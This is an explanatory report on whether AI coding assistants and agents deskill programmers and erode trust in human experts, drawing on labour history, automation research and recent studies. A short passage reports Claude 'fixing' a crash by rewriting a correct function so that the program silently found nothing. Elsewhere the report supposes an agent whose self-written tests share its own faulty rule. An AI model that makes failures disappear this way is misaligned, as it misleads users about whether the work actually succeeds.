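# AI as the Default Reference in Software Engineering: Deskilling and Trust in Human Expertise

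## How programmers find answers, and what deskilling means

Programmers constantly need to find things out, such as what an error message means, which function does a given job, or why a colleague built a module the way they did. In the 2010s they used search engines, read official documentation, asked colleagues, and consulted public question-and-answer sites, of which Stack Overflow was the best known. Since the end of 2022, many have turned to AI systems first. These systems answer in seconds, and the newer ones can often fix the code as well.

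Some researchers and working programmers fear that the habit of asking AI first is eroding skill across the profession, and with it the standing of the people programmers used to ask. Others think programmers are trading old skills for new ones, as they did with earlier tools. They disagree partly because "deskilling" and "trust" each have several meanings, and writers often cite evidence about one meaning as if it applied to another.

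### An unfamiliar error in 2015

Suppose that in 2015 a programmer named Ines is writing a Python program that loads a list of customers from a file. The program stops at the name José with an error she has never seen before, `UnicodeDecodeError: 'utf-8' codec can't decode byte 0xe9`.

Ines pastes the error message into Google. The top result is a Stack Overflow page where a stranger asked about the same error three years earlier. One person explains that computers store letters as numbers using several incompatible tables, and that the stranger's file uses an older table than Python expects. Another suggests making Python skip whatever it cannot read. A third warns that this will silently turn José into Jos. Ines has to choose, so she reads all of it and learns something about text encodings that she had not set out to learn. In *Agents That Teach*, Mehra, Suri and colleagues (2026) call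 this incidental learning and argue that much of a programmer's expertise has historically come from it. Theirs is a position paper from the consulting firm Accenture, and it does not measure how programmers learn.

A programmer who reads a Stack Overflow page without posting leaves the page unchanged, and nobody else learns anything from her visit. Such silent readers were common. In *What is Stack Overflow's goal?*, the blogger jlericson (2014) reported that every programmer he had met knew the site and about half had never opened an account, though he called this purely anecdotal.

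A stranger can't tell Ines which old table her file uses, so she asks Tomas, at the next desk. He knows that the file comes from the accounts department's ageing system, which exports in a format called Windows-1252 and which the firm will replace in the spring. Nobody has written this down. It is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people carry in their heads, such as why someone built a system as they did. Ines learns it from Tomas, and he learns that somebody is building on the accounts export. Unless one of them adds a comment to the code, their conversation leaves no record. Programmers spend a good deal of their day on local questions like this. Ko, DeLine and Venolia, in *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams*, watched seventeen developers at a large software company in 90-minute sessions. One of the things the developers most often tried to find out was what their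 coworkers were doing and what was happening with their shared code.

Not every answer in 2015 came from a person, though. Large companies had tools for searching their own code, which let programmers settle questions without interrupting anybody. Sadowski, Stolee and Elbaum (2015) studied one at Google in *How Developers Search for Code*. In a 2022 talk for Never Work in Theory, Stolee put its use at 12 searches per developer per day.

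### How Stack Overflow works

If Ines had found no page about her error, she could have written the question herself. Joel Spolsky and Jeff Atwood launched Stack Overflow in September 2008 so that programmers could ask such questions. In Joel on Software's *Stack Overflow Launches* (2008), Spolsky compared each question to a Wikipedia article on one extremely narrow problem. He wrote that it should appear on the site once and still be useful to programmers twenty years later.

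Anyone may answer a posted question. Readers vote answers up or down, and the site lists them by votes instead of by time. The person who asked can mark one as the *accepted answer*, which in Spolsky's design went above all the others. Sorting by votes puts any back-and-forth out of order, as Spolsky intended. If Kathy's answer prompts Fred to clarify his question, Fred should edit the question and Kathy should edit her answer, so that the next reader finds a clean question and answer.

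Votes also affect the *reputation* points of a post's writer. According to Stack Overflow's *What is reputation?*, a help page for the company's private-team version, the writer gains 10 points for an upvote and 15 for an accepted answer, and loses 2 for a downvote. Anyone who downvotes an answer also loses 1 point. The page calls reputation "a rough measurement of how much the community trusts you". Users with more points gain powers over other people's posts, and those at the top levels have many of the moderators' tools. Users long needed 15 points to upvote and 125 to downvote, as Stack Overflow (2025) noted when it introduced "free votes" for newcomers.

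Users with enough reputation can also close a question, which stops new answers. If someone posts Ines's error again, these users close the question as a *duplicate* and link to the older page. For most of the site's history they also closed questions that invited opinions, such as which framework is best. The site's regulars did this because they saw themselves as building a library. Skeet (2018), in *Stack Overflow Culture*, described the goal as a repository of high-quality questions and answers, and doubted whether people arriving with a problem knew this. Closing a duplicate helps later readers but can feel insulting to the person who asked. The company has since loosened the rules, and in early 2026 it made open-ended questions available to all users (Stack Overflow, 2026). By then, the number of new questions had dropped to a small fraction of its peak.

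A *knowledge community* is a group whose members answer each other's questions in public and keep the answers for later readers. Stack Overflow is the most important example here, but a public mailing list for users of a database program is also one.

### From autocomplete to coding agents

Code editors have completed half-typed function names for decades. In 2021 the code-hosting company GitHub previewed Copilot, which predicted whole lines and functions from the code around the cursor. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and programmers could now paste in an error message, get an explanation in plain language and ask follow-up questions. Such a chat assistant had no information about a project beyond what the programmer pasted in. *Coding agents* removed this limit. These AI systems read, write, run and test code over many steps with little human input. To fix a failing payment form,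 for example, an agent opens the relevant files, makes a change, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Mehra and colleagues describe programmers using agents such as Claude Code and Cursor for debugging, restructuring old code, reviewing changes and writing documentation. As of December 2026 agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies, though they still make mistakes.

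### The same error in 2026

Suppose Ines encounters her error in 2026 and pastes it into a chat assistant. The assistant explains text encodings and corrects the line of code. She can ask why the correction works, and ask again if she does not follow, which she could not do with a three-year-old web page. She may therefore learn more than she did in 2015, or she may copy the line and move on. Either way, the conversation is private, so other programmers will not find it through Google or learn from it. Other programmers also have not voted on the answer or left a warning under it.

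With a coding agent, she may never see the error. She asks for a customer import, and the agent writes one, runs it, hits the error, changes the encoding, runs it again and reports success. The agent leaves a changed line in the project's code, perhaps with a comment, and a log of its steps that she could read but probably won't. Tomas doesn't hear that anyone is using the accounts export, and Ines learns that the firm will replace it in the spring only if somebody has written that down where the agent can find it.

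Mehra and colleagues use the term *knowledge debt* for the changes by an agent that build up in this way without the developer fully understanding them, and that make it harder for her to debug the code alone later. The metaphor is a good one, but there is no way to measure the debt yet, which they list as future work.

### Losing a skill, never forming it, no longer needing it

In this report, *deskilling* means a fall in the skill that workers have or that their jobs require, caused by a change in tools or in how work is organised. The idea comes from the study of industrial labour, and *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) takes it from Harry Braverman's work and applies it to software. Workers' skill and the skill their jobs require do not always fall together. For example, a firm that used to hire specialists to write database queries may now hire people who describe the query to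 an agent. The job then requires less skill, but the specialists who left can still write queries.

When workers themselves become less skilled, it matters a great deal whether they ever had the skill. *Skill atrophy* is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Tomas spent ten years tracing crashes by hand, then gave the task to an agent for two years, and now he is slow and unsure when the agent is unavailable. *Skill formation* is learning a skill for the first time. A graduate who joined the firm in 2025 and has passed every crash to an agent since her first day has not lost the skill, because she never learned to trace a crash.

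Skill atrophy and skill formation call for different evidence. To show atrophy, a researcher has to establish that people had the skill earlier. To study formation, a researcher can compare people who learn with the tool and people who learn without it, as long as both groups take the final test unaided. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) use a thought experiment to explain why the test must be unaided, in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*. Learners with a good assistant will outperform the others while they have it, and their results will hide how little some of them have learned until they lose it.

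Even careful reviews can blur the distinction between skill formation and skill loss. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes, under the heading of skill atrophy, a randomised trial in which mostly junior engineers did exercises with a Python library, some with AI help, and took a comprehension quiz straight afterwards. The quiz measured what they learned during the exercises, so it tells us very little about whether experienced programmers forget what they know.

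*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing together three terms that medical writers use for these problems: deskilling, which in their narrower usage means atrophy; never-skilling, the failure to form a skill; and mis-skilling, the learning of a distorted one. A programmer is mis-skilled if an assistant has offered to skip unreadable characters so often that she now thinks this is how to read a file. The article also points out that a single doctor's expertise is uneven, which is true of programmers too. Someone with twenty years of Java is a beginner in their first week of Rust, so questions about skill formation also apply to experienced programmers.

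A skill can also become unnecessary. Few programmers can write the machine instructions that their compilers produce, and few employers mind. Macnamara and colleagues, who are worried about skill loss, grant that people may not need to maintain a skill once AI performs the task almost perfectly in almost all circumstances. They expect human skill to keep its value where new kinds of problem keep turning up, or where the tool can be biased, offline or wrong. A drop in unaided debugging is a serious loss only if someone will have to debug unaided, and that can't be determined from a test score.

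However, practicing one skill may be how people learn another. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) observes that developers most often hand AI tasks that include the small scripts and simple database work juniors used to do, while employers increasingly want newcomers who can review code critically and make design decisions. If people learn to review code by first writing a lot of it, a firm that no longer needs them to write code could still suffer if they lack that practice.

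### Reliance, trust and deference

*Reliance* means using a source's answer in one's work, whether or not one believes it is accurate. *Trust* is the belief that a source's answers are correct enough to act on. Ines relies on the assistant when she pastes its line into her program. If a release is due, she may do so with little trust, thinking there is a fair chance that the line is wrong. She may also trust Tomas to know the answer but be unable to rely on him because he is on holiday.

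Research on automation has not always distinguished trust from reliance. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022), a paper on AI systems that explain their outputs, cites two experiments that both set out to measure trust. One counted how often people went along with the machine, which is a measure of reliance, and the other used a questionnaire. The paper also cites an experiment in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them equally. Programmers show a similar gap between trust and reliance. In Stack Overflow's annual survey (2026), 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day, while 12% did not trust it for most work tasks.

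Whether more reliance is good or bad depends on whether the advice is correct. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) describe over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A programmer who accepts every suggestion from a very accurate assistant will do well on average, but over-relies whenever the assistant is wrong. Their review found 22 studies that measured reliance objectively, but 20 of them used novices, so they are a weak basis for conclusions about professionals.

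Where the advice is a number, researchers can measure reliance by degree. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that they move after hearing it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If Ines thinks a repair will take ten days, an assistant suggests four, and she settles on seven, the weight she gave the advice is (7 − 10) / (4 − 10), or 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it completely.

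*Deference* is adopting a source's answer over one's own judgement or another source's answer. If Tomas tells Ines that the file is in Windows-1252, the assistant names a different encoding, and she goes with the assistant's answer, she has deferred to the assistant, and she might be right to do so. Deference is stronger than reliance, which does not require disagreement.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it enough, even when it is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, which covers two kinds of error. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, an AI reviewer passes a change without comment, and the programmer overlooks a security hole she would have caught by reading the change herself. In a commission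 error, people act on bad advice, as when she accepts the suggestion to skip unreadable characters and corrupts the customer list. Neither error shows that she has lost any skill. According to Macnamara and colleagues, automation bias can be distinguished from skill loss by taking the automation away, which ends the bias but does not restore a lost skill.

### Asking people less often, and trusting them less

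A programmer's *first stop* is the source she consults first, which may not be the one she trusts most. Ines may ask the assistant before Tomas because it is quick, because it is available at midnight, or because she doesn't want to look ignorant in front of him. If she would still take his word over the assistant's, she is asking him fewer questions but has not lost trust in him.

Even before chat assistants existed, reasons like these led people to stop asking each other questions. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* (2025) describes how its writer stopped posting questions around 2014 because the site felt unwelcoming, though the writer still remembers it with affection. Conversely, if a company requires a senior engineer's approval for every change, juniors will keep asking for it long after they have stopped believing that it catches anything.

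Counts of questions can show whether AI tools caused programmers to ask fewer questions, if there is a comparison group. The usual method is *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose a firm gives an AI assistant to one of two similar teams. Questions to colleagues fall from 50 to 30 a week in that team, and from 50 to 45 in the other. The estimated effect is 15 fewer questions a week, assuming both teams would otherwise have changed by the same amount. These counts don't measure what the first team thinks of its colleagues' answers, so a researcher would have to ask its members.

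## The case that expertise is being lost

The fear that programmers are losing their expertise rests partly on arguments older than AI assistants. These include the argument, from the history of factories and offices, that employers profit when work needs less skill, and research on the psychology of control rooms, which suggests that people can lose skill even when nobody wants them to. Since early 2026, working engineers have added accounts of their own experiences.

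### Planning the work and doing it

Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith and pipefitter, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that managers under capitalism take the planning of work away from the people who do it. His main example is Frederick Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management". In 1880, a machinist decided for himself how fast to run his lathe, how deep to cut and when to sharpen the tool. Taylor counted twelve such variables, spent twenty-six years testing combinations of them and put the results on a slide rule. After that, his machinists followed instructions instead of making these decisions themselves.

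Braverman drew three principles from this: managers gather the workers' knowledge, keep it in a planning department, and use it to dictate each step of the job. He called the second principle the separation of conception from execution. This separation gives the employer control and makes labour cheaper, because someone who follows instructions needs less training than someone who plans.

Braverman thought this had already happened to computing. In the punched-card offices of the 1940s, one person learned to run every machine and program it by wiring a panel. When companies bought computers, they divided the work among systems analysts, programmers, console operators and typists who punched the cards. Then they divided programming too, and by 1974, in his view, most programmers merely translated other people's designs into code, which took a few months to learn. Philip Kraft argued in *Programmers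 and Managers* (1977) that managers had "de-skilled" programming to save money. *A book review* quotes his formula of more product from "fewer skilled, and therefore fewer expensive, workers".

The next forty years did not go that way. Programmers in the 2010s commonly designed software as well as coding it, and employers paid them well. Braverman answered this sort of objection by arguing that a growing industry promotes some of its workers while filling the jobs below them with less skilled people, so growth hides the decline. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that he also rejected the idea that all work gets steadily simpler, which he considered too simple a version of his thesis.

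Newport, in *Be Wary of Digital Deskilling*, applies Braverman's argument to coding agents. He was responding to Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code, who had described running five agents at once and moving between them to check and redirect their work. Newport thinks this takes much less skill than writing good code and expects it to leave fewer, worse-paid jobs. Dash (2026) expects the same for people who write standard business software, because lower-paid product staff could hand that coding to an AI system. Some engineers also complain about the pace of work. Haldar, in *Does AI Make Programming Feel Like Factory Work?*, quotes a New York Times report in which three Amazon engineers said that managers increasingly pushed them to use AI, though other engineers there welcomed the change.

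Unlike Taylor's machinist, Cherny keeps the planning and gives away the execution. But an agent that builds a payment form also decides how to store the payments and what to do when a card fails. A developer who accepts those decisions without considering them is no longer doing the planning either.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) describes designers of automated industrial plants who think human operators are unreliable and automate as much as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, and they also have to watch the system and take over when it fails.

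Taking over from an automated system requires practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may be a novice again. If the process then swings back and forth under his control, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged. He also needs more skill than usual, because he takes over only when something is already wrong.

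An operator's knowledge fades as well. People remember best what they use often, and Bainbridge argued that operators learn how a plant behaves only by acting on it and seeing the results, so a classroom course is a poor substitute. Operators also need a current picture of what the plant is doing. In plants run by hand, they might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to build this picture, but someone who has to step in suddenly has no time to do so.

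Watching is also hard, because even motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. A deeper problem is that the operator has to judge the computer's decisions, even though the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

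The people supervising automated plants in 1983 had once run plants by hand, and she reported concern that later generations would lack the skills those supervisors relied on. She also suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest spending on training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene. At one plant she knew of, the operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present.

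### Reviewing an agent's code

Suppose an agent writes nearly all the code at Ines's firm, including the program that charges customers' cards each month. Ines reads and approves thirty changes a day, and for months almost all of them are fine. Then one night the program charges four thousand customers twice. The agent tries to fix the fault and fails, so Ines has to take over a problem that was too hard for the agent. She last traced a fault like this by hand a year ago. She approved the program in pieces and has no clear picture of how it works as a whole. When her first repair fails, she doesn't know whether she misunderstood the fault or fixed it badly.

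Ines was supposed to catch the error in review, but reading thirty changes a day that are nearly always correct is much like watching a display on which little happens. The firm's automated tests serve as alarms, but the agent wrote those too, so if its code uses the wrong rule for when a card counts as charged, the tests may use the same rule. Ines learned to debug before there were agents, but the graduate who joined in 2025, and who will one day be the reviewer, did not.

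*AI and the ironies of automation* makes the same comparison for office work in general, where agents act and a person watches them. The comparison is good, except that a plant operator may have only minutes to act, while Ines can often restore yesterday's version of the program and think for a week. Bainbridge wrote that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not short of time. Her argument therefore applies best to software failures that nobody can undo, such as leaked customer data, and to faults that go unnoticed for months.

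### How reliance feeds on itself

Bainbridge explained why unused skills fade. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of why people don't notice this and practise, based on interviews at an accounting firm that lost a skill to its software. The paper uses the term "skill erosion" because "deskilling", in Braverman's sense, can mean a deliberate policy of managers, and nobody at the firm had planned the loss.

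Their explanation starts with a burdensome task. Suppose Tomas has to find out why some reports fail whenever the clocks change. He could study time zones until such work became easier, or he could give the job to an agent, which is easier immediately. The agent keeps succeeding, so Tomas relaxes. He stops following what it does, updating his own knowledge, and checking the results. As his skill declines, the task becomes harder for him than it was at the start, so he has more reason to give the next one to the agent, and the cycle repeats.

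Managers can go through a similar cycle. The team delivers more with the tool, so its managers see no reason to insist on training or practice. The workers then pay even less attention to the task. The loss of skill becomes visible only when people have to do the task without the tool.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that the accountants relied heavily on their software because it rarely failed and could handle the complicated parts. The software's explanations of its calculations also encouraged reliance. The accountants seldom read them but felt reassured that they could. A programmer who can ask an agent to explain any line may feel the same reassurance.

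This model is built from one firm, so it shows how such a loop can work but very little about how often it occurs. Programmers may also be less prone to it than those accountants were, because coding agents still make mistakes, and a programmer who regularly catches them has a reason to keep checking. If so, the danger grows as the agents improve and programmers find fewer mistakes to catch.

### Cognitive debt

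Programmers use the term *technical debt* for shortcuts in code that make later changes slower. In February 2026, the computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey wrote about a different kind of debt, a lack of understanding among the people who maintain the code (Storey, 2026). She described a student team that had been adding features quickly to a product. By week seven or eight, the students could not make a simple change without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but when she questioned them, none could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts fitted together.

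*Cognitive debt* is the gap between what a team understands about its software and what it needs to understand to work on it. Storey took the idea from the computer scientist Peter Naur, who held that a program is partly a theory in its developers' minds of what the program does, why, and how they could change it. Developers build some of this theory when they write code by hand, even if they don't mean to, but may not when they accept generated code. Mehra and colleagues' "knowledge debt" is a similar idea, as is "comprehension debt", which usually refers to one person's understanding.

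Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, distinguishes two ways of delegating mental work. *Cognitive offloading* is the sensible delegation of a limited task, such as using a spell-checker. *Cognitive surrender*, a term she takes from Shaw and Nave, means adopting an AI system's output with hardly any scrutiny. Shaw and Nave found that surrender raises people's confidence even when the AI is wrong, which may be why teams do not notice the debt. Storey also warns that team members can lose track of who knows what when each consults an AI system alone.

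Storey grants that incomplete understanding is not new. No one person understands all of a large system, and programmers have long copied answers from Stack Overflow that they could not explain. She worries about how fast the gap between code and programmers' understanding of it can now grow. Some readers replied that clear specifications and careful reviews would prevent this, and that cognitive debt is therefore just bad engineering. In a follow-up post, Storey (2026) agreed in principle, but answered that AI makes new code so easy to produce that even disciplined teams would have to slow down on purpose.

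A small experiment supports the basic idea. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and developers write one short piece of Java by hand and another with a chat assistant. The participants then looked for errors the researchers had planted in both, such as a plus changed to a minus. On average, they finished 20% faster in the code they had written themselves and found 11% more of the errors. Those who relied heavily on the assistant and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. But the programs were tiny, and the participants had only just finished them. For a team returning to a large system after six months, the gap might be much wider, or it might be narrower because the team had forgotten its handwritten code as well.

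Cognitive debt is different from deskilling. An excellent engineer who has never read a program does not understand it, but she has lost no skill. In Bainbridge's terms, she lacks the current picture of the plant but still knows how plants behave. The two problems make each other worse because working out what an unfamiliar program does takes skill. Strong engineers on a team with high cognitive debt can recover that understanding by reading the code. If they have also forgotten how to trace a fault, the team has to ask the agent and trust its explanation.

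### What engineers say

First-hand reports from working engineers are good evidence of what some people experience, but not of how common that experience is.

*Stack Underflow* (Malouf, 2026) gives the most direct account of a lost skill. Malouf, who has been coding for over a decade and works at a big technology company, recently took a coding test partly for fun. Malouf could have taught the solution to the simple problem but could not write it, and gave up. Malouf calls this a "de-skilling epidemic" and believes colleagues are in the same position. But engineers rehearsed for such tests long before AI because daily work seldom resembles them, so without an earlier score we can't say how much of the failure is new.

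Malouf also admits to sometimes answering a colleague's difficult question by pasting the conversation into an agent and rewording its answer. The colleague believes he has consulted an experienced engineer. If he finds out, he has little reason to ask Malouf next time, since he could have asked the agent himself.

*Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires* (Srinivasa Desikan, 2026) collects accounts from different levels of the profession. A junior engineer in San Francisco said he had become "basically a proxy to Claude Code", passing on his manager's instructions, and grieved for a skill that had taken years to build. The developer Namanyay Goel realised during a ChatGPT outage that he had stopped reading documentation and now pasted in error messages without working out what they meant. Simon Willison, who has programmed for 25 years, can run four agents on four problems but is worn out by eleven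 in the morning. Srinivasa Desikan warns that the most widely read accounts come from the top of the profession, and that the forum Hacker News leans towards founders and senior engineers.

Few of these engineers want to give up the tools. Addy Osmani, an engineer at Anthropic, writes that nothing in his workday now forces him to think critically, and that unused skills will probably fade faster than people expect. Yet TechRadar's *Skills you stop exercising are going to go away* reports that he does not oppose coding agents. Willison (2026) thinks that it hardly matters whether anyone understands code that fetches and displays some data, but that a team slows down when nobody understands the core of its application.

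*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich et al., 2026) reviews 76 such sources, mostly from outside academic journals. The writers describe harder debugging, knowledge scattered across teams, and gaps in understanding that stayed hidden while the code worked and passed its tests. The review covers sources chosen because they discuss the problem, so teams that have no trouble with AI-written code are largely missing. It does not estimate how common cognitive debt is.

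### The claims the case depends on

Even if every story above is true, the profession may not be losing its expertise. The full case holds only if most of the following are true.

1. Developers now take to AI the questions they used to take to people.
2. They believe AI over human experts, including when the expert is right.
3. AI tools caused the collapse in public questions, and private conversations with an assistant do not replace what later readers gained from them.
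4. Colleagues ask and teach each other less, so that what Tomas knows about the accounts export leaves the firm when he does.
5. Delegating to AI causes skill atrophy in experienced programmers and prevents skill formation in newcomers.
6. Programmers and their managers fail to notice the loss in time to correct it.
7. Somebody will still need the lost skills, because agents will go on failing at problems that people then have to solve. Bainbridge's argument depends on this. Braverman's does not, since programmers whose skills nobody needs have lost their bargaining power however well the agents work.

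## The case that skills are changing and the alarm is premature

Programmers have been giving up skills since the 1940s, and their profession has grown throughout that time. Many people who are calm about AI see the decline of hand coding as the next step in that history. Others object only that researchers have hardly measured the loss people worry about, and make no prediction about skills.

### Skills that programmers gave up before

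Tim O'Reilly argues in *The End of Programming as We Know It* that each time programming changed, the old skills became "obsolescent", meaning still useful but no longer essential, and there were more programmers afterwards. The first programmers connected circuits by hand for each calculation. Their successors flipped switches to enter instructions in binary, and later wrote *assembly language*, which gives the machine's basic instructions readable names. Then came languages such as Fortran and C, which a program called a *compiler* translates into machine instructions. His history continues through operating systems, which spared most programmers from writing code to control disks and printers, to the web.

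Programmers did not always welcome these changes. Haldar's *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers* describes deep resistance to the first compilers in the 1950s. Grady Booch, IBM's chief scientist for software engineering, says in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The third golden age of software engineering* that programmers feared for their jobs then too. He tells today's developers, "Your tools are changing, but your problems are not." At Ines's firm, for example, somebody has to decide when a card counts as charged, whether the code is in assembly, Python or English.

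O'Reilly also offers a reply to Braverman, who thought that dividing up skilled work left jobs that took little training. The economic historian James Bessen compared the wage records of early nineteenth-century textile mills with those of the home-based weavers they replaced. The supposedly unskilled mill workers took about as long to reach full pay as apprentice weavers had, which suggests that they were learning a different skill of similar difficulty. But workers can still lose out when skills change. Wages stayed flat or fell for most of the first fifty years, partly because the mill owners kept the gains.

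Some engineers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, think about their own work this way. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. One was glad to have learned to build linked lists, a basic way of storing data that modern languages handle automatically, but did not miss doing it. Another pointed out that most engineers lost their deep understanding of computer memory when they moved to higher-level languages. A third thought that worrying about "getting rusty" only makes sense if coding will one day go back to how it was.

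### Is an AI model like a compiler?

Almost nobody reads the machine instructions that a compiler produces, because programmers can rely on the compiler. If they can rely on AI models in the same way, they could stop reading the Python that models write.

The usual objection is that a model is unpredictable. Martin Fowler, a well-known writer on software design, says in duncan.dev's *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction* that he could compile a Fortran function a hundred times and get exactly the same bugs, but running a saved prompt again may give him a different program. Vando, in *Nondeterminism's not the problem*, shows that this can't be the main difference. A compiler could choose at random where in the processor to keep each number, and its programs would still do what the programmer wrote. And a user can switch off most of a model's randomness, and it will then make the same mistakes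 every time.

Vando argues that prompts differ from code because their meaning isn't defined. Java has an 892-page specification that defines what each piece of code does, so if a program behaves otherwise, the compiler has a bug that somebody can fix. Suppose Ines asks an agent to "retry failed payments". Her prompt doesn't say how many times to retry or how soon, or what to do if the bank took the money but its reply got lost, in which case a retry charges the customer twice. The agent makes these choices, perhaps without Ines knowing about them, whereas in Python she would have to write down an answer to each question, even if she chose badly.

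The blogger Keles argues that even a model that never made an outright error would not be a compiler, because many different programs satisfy the same request. Every higher-level language takes some decisions away from the programmer, such as where in memory to put the data. Prompting does too, but without anything comparable to a language's definition to limit what she gives up.

Giving a model code instead of English removes much of this ambiguity, but not all of it. In Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), a security engineer asked three leading models to translate a C function that adds one to a number into Python. All three wrote the obvious line. But a C integer has a maximum size, and the language does not define what happens when a program exceeds it, whereas a Python integer keeps growing. A model cannot translate the function exactly without knowing what the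 original programmer expected at the limit. Most human programmers would have written the same line, so the example is weak evidence that models are careless, but it does show that a model's translation, unlike a compiler's, is not guaranteed to preserve the original program's behavior.

The engineer's other example is more worrying. A user's copy of a plagiarism detector crashed, and Claude blamed a complicated function and rewrote it. The crash disappeared, but the program now found nothing. The original function had been fine, but two of the user's files had names that differed only in capitalization, and a Mac normally treats such names as the same.

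### Tests, specifications and better models

The engineer could tell from the detector's empty output and failed automated tests that Claude's repair was wrong. People who defend the compiler analogy rely on checks like these. In *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, Haldar replies to critics that engineers have always used specifications, tests and feedback to build reliable systems from unreliable parts.

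AI can produce impressive results where good tests exist. *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026) describes a group that used AI to copy the behaviour of an existing compiler for Cobol, an old business language, and had 70,000 lines of Rust, a modern language, in three days. Fowler concludes that good regression tests, which check that a program still behaves as it did before, are extremely valuable. But the group also had an unusually complete specification, because anyone could run the old compiler to see what the new one should do, whereas Ines has no old program that already handles failed payments correctly.

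Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, go further and turn a model into part of a real compiler. The programmer writes only a specification. For the largest number in a list, she writes that the answer is in the list and that no number in the list is larger, without explaining how to find it. A model then writes the code and a proof that the code meets the specification, and a conventional program called a verifier checks the proof. The specification must also allow exactly one output for each input. If q(x, o) means that output o satisfies the specification for input x, the model has to prove that

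q(x, o₁) and q(x, o₂) together imply o₁ = o₂

for every valid input, and also that some satisfactory output exists. A specification that said only "load the customers without crashing" would fail, because a list with José and a list with Jos would both satisfy it. Once a specification passes, the programmer hardly ever needs to read the code. She still depends on the verifier having no bugs, and the specification does not control how fast the program runs.

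This answers Vando's objection by giving the prompt a precise meaning, but the programmer then has to supply that meaning. Keles expects specifying and checking software to become the core skill. That work is demanding, and the programmer can't do all of it in advance. *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* (2026) points out that a large system involves many small design decisions that nobody can foresee before building it.

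Better models also make fewer outright errors, and a good one may notice that a retry could charge a customer twice, or ask Ines what she wants. A skilled human programmer does the same with a manager's vague request. Everyday prompting is therefore more like delegating to a colleague than like compiling. A manager can delegate without being able to write the code, but someone still has to be able to judge the work.

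### Working in more languages and on more kinds of task

If programmers are exchanging old skills for new ones, they should now be doing things they could not do before, and there is good evidence that they are. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) followed 5,346 developers on GitHub for 28 months. In the month when a developer first published code labelled as co-written with Claude Code, the number of programming languages she used rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9 before. The number of languages that were new to her rose by 1.2. Developers who had worked in few languages began using two to three times as many new ones as equally active developers with wider experience.

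About two-thirds of the rise in languages remained when Quispe and Xu left out all the code labelled as Claude's, although unlabelled code may also come from an AI. More seriously, a developer may install Claude Code because she has just started a project in an unfamiliar language, in which case the project explains part of the rise. *GenAI and the nature of work* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2025) describes an earlier study of GitHub Copilot that used a natural experiment with 187,489 developers. According to MIT Sloan, those with access to Copilot increased their cumulative exposure to new languages by nearly 22% relative to the baseline.

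Developers themselves report this broadening. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues, 2026) asked developers at Microsoft whether AI let them do anything at work that they could not do before. Of the 331 answers analysed, 45% described familiar work done faster, 36.9% described work that had been out of reach or not worth the effort, and 12.4% described new kinds of work, such as directing agents and setting standards for them. These shares may overstate the gains, because the question prompted people to list gains and fewer than one in ten of those invited replied. Employees at Anthropic estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it.

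However, developers can produce something in a new language without knowing the language. Quispe and Xu say that they measure what developers can deliver, and do not claim that a Python programmer learns to write Rust unaided. One Anthropic engineer, who normally works on the parts of a program that users don't see, built a complicated user interface that surprised the company's designers. He told them, "Claude did this - I just prompted it." He had gained a capability, and perhaps some skill in directing an agent, but we can't tell from his account whether he learned to design interfaces. Choudhuri and colleagues warn that developers who stop learning as they take on a wider range of work may become "hollow orchestrators", approving work they can no longer judge.

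### How little researchers have measured

The evidence for skill loss has a similar gap. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence in software engineering as "documented concern, causal evidence pending". This overlooks the randomised trial with the Python library, but that trial concerned skill formation, not skill loss. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) also says that research in the field has not yet established that AI causes developers to lose skills.

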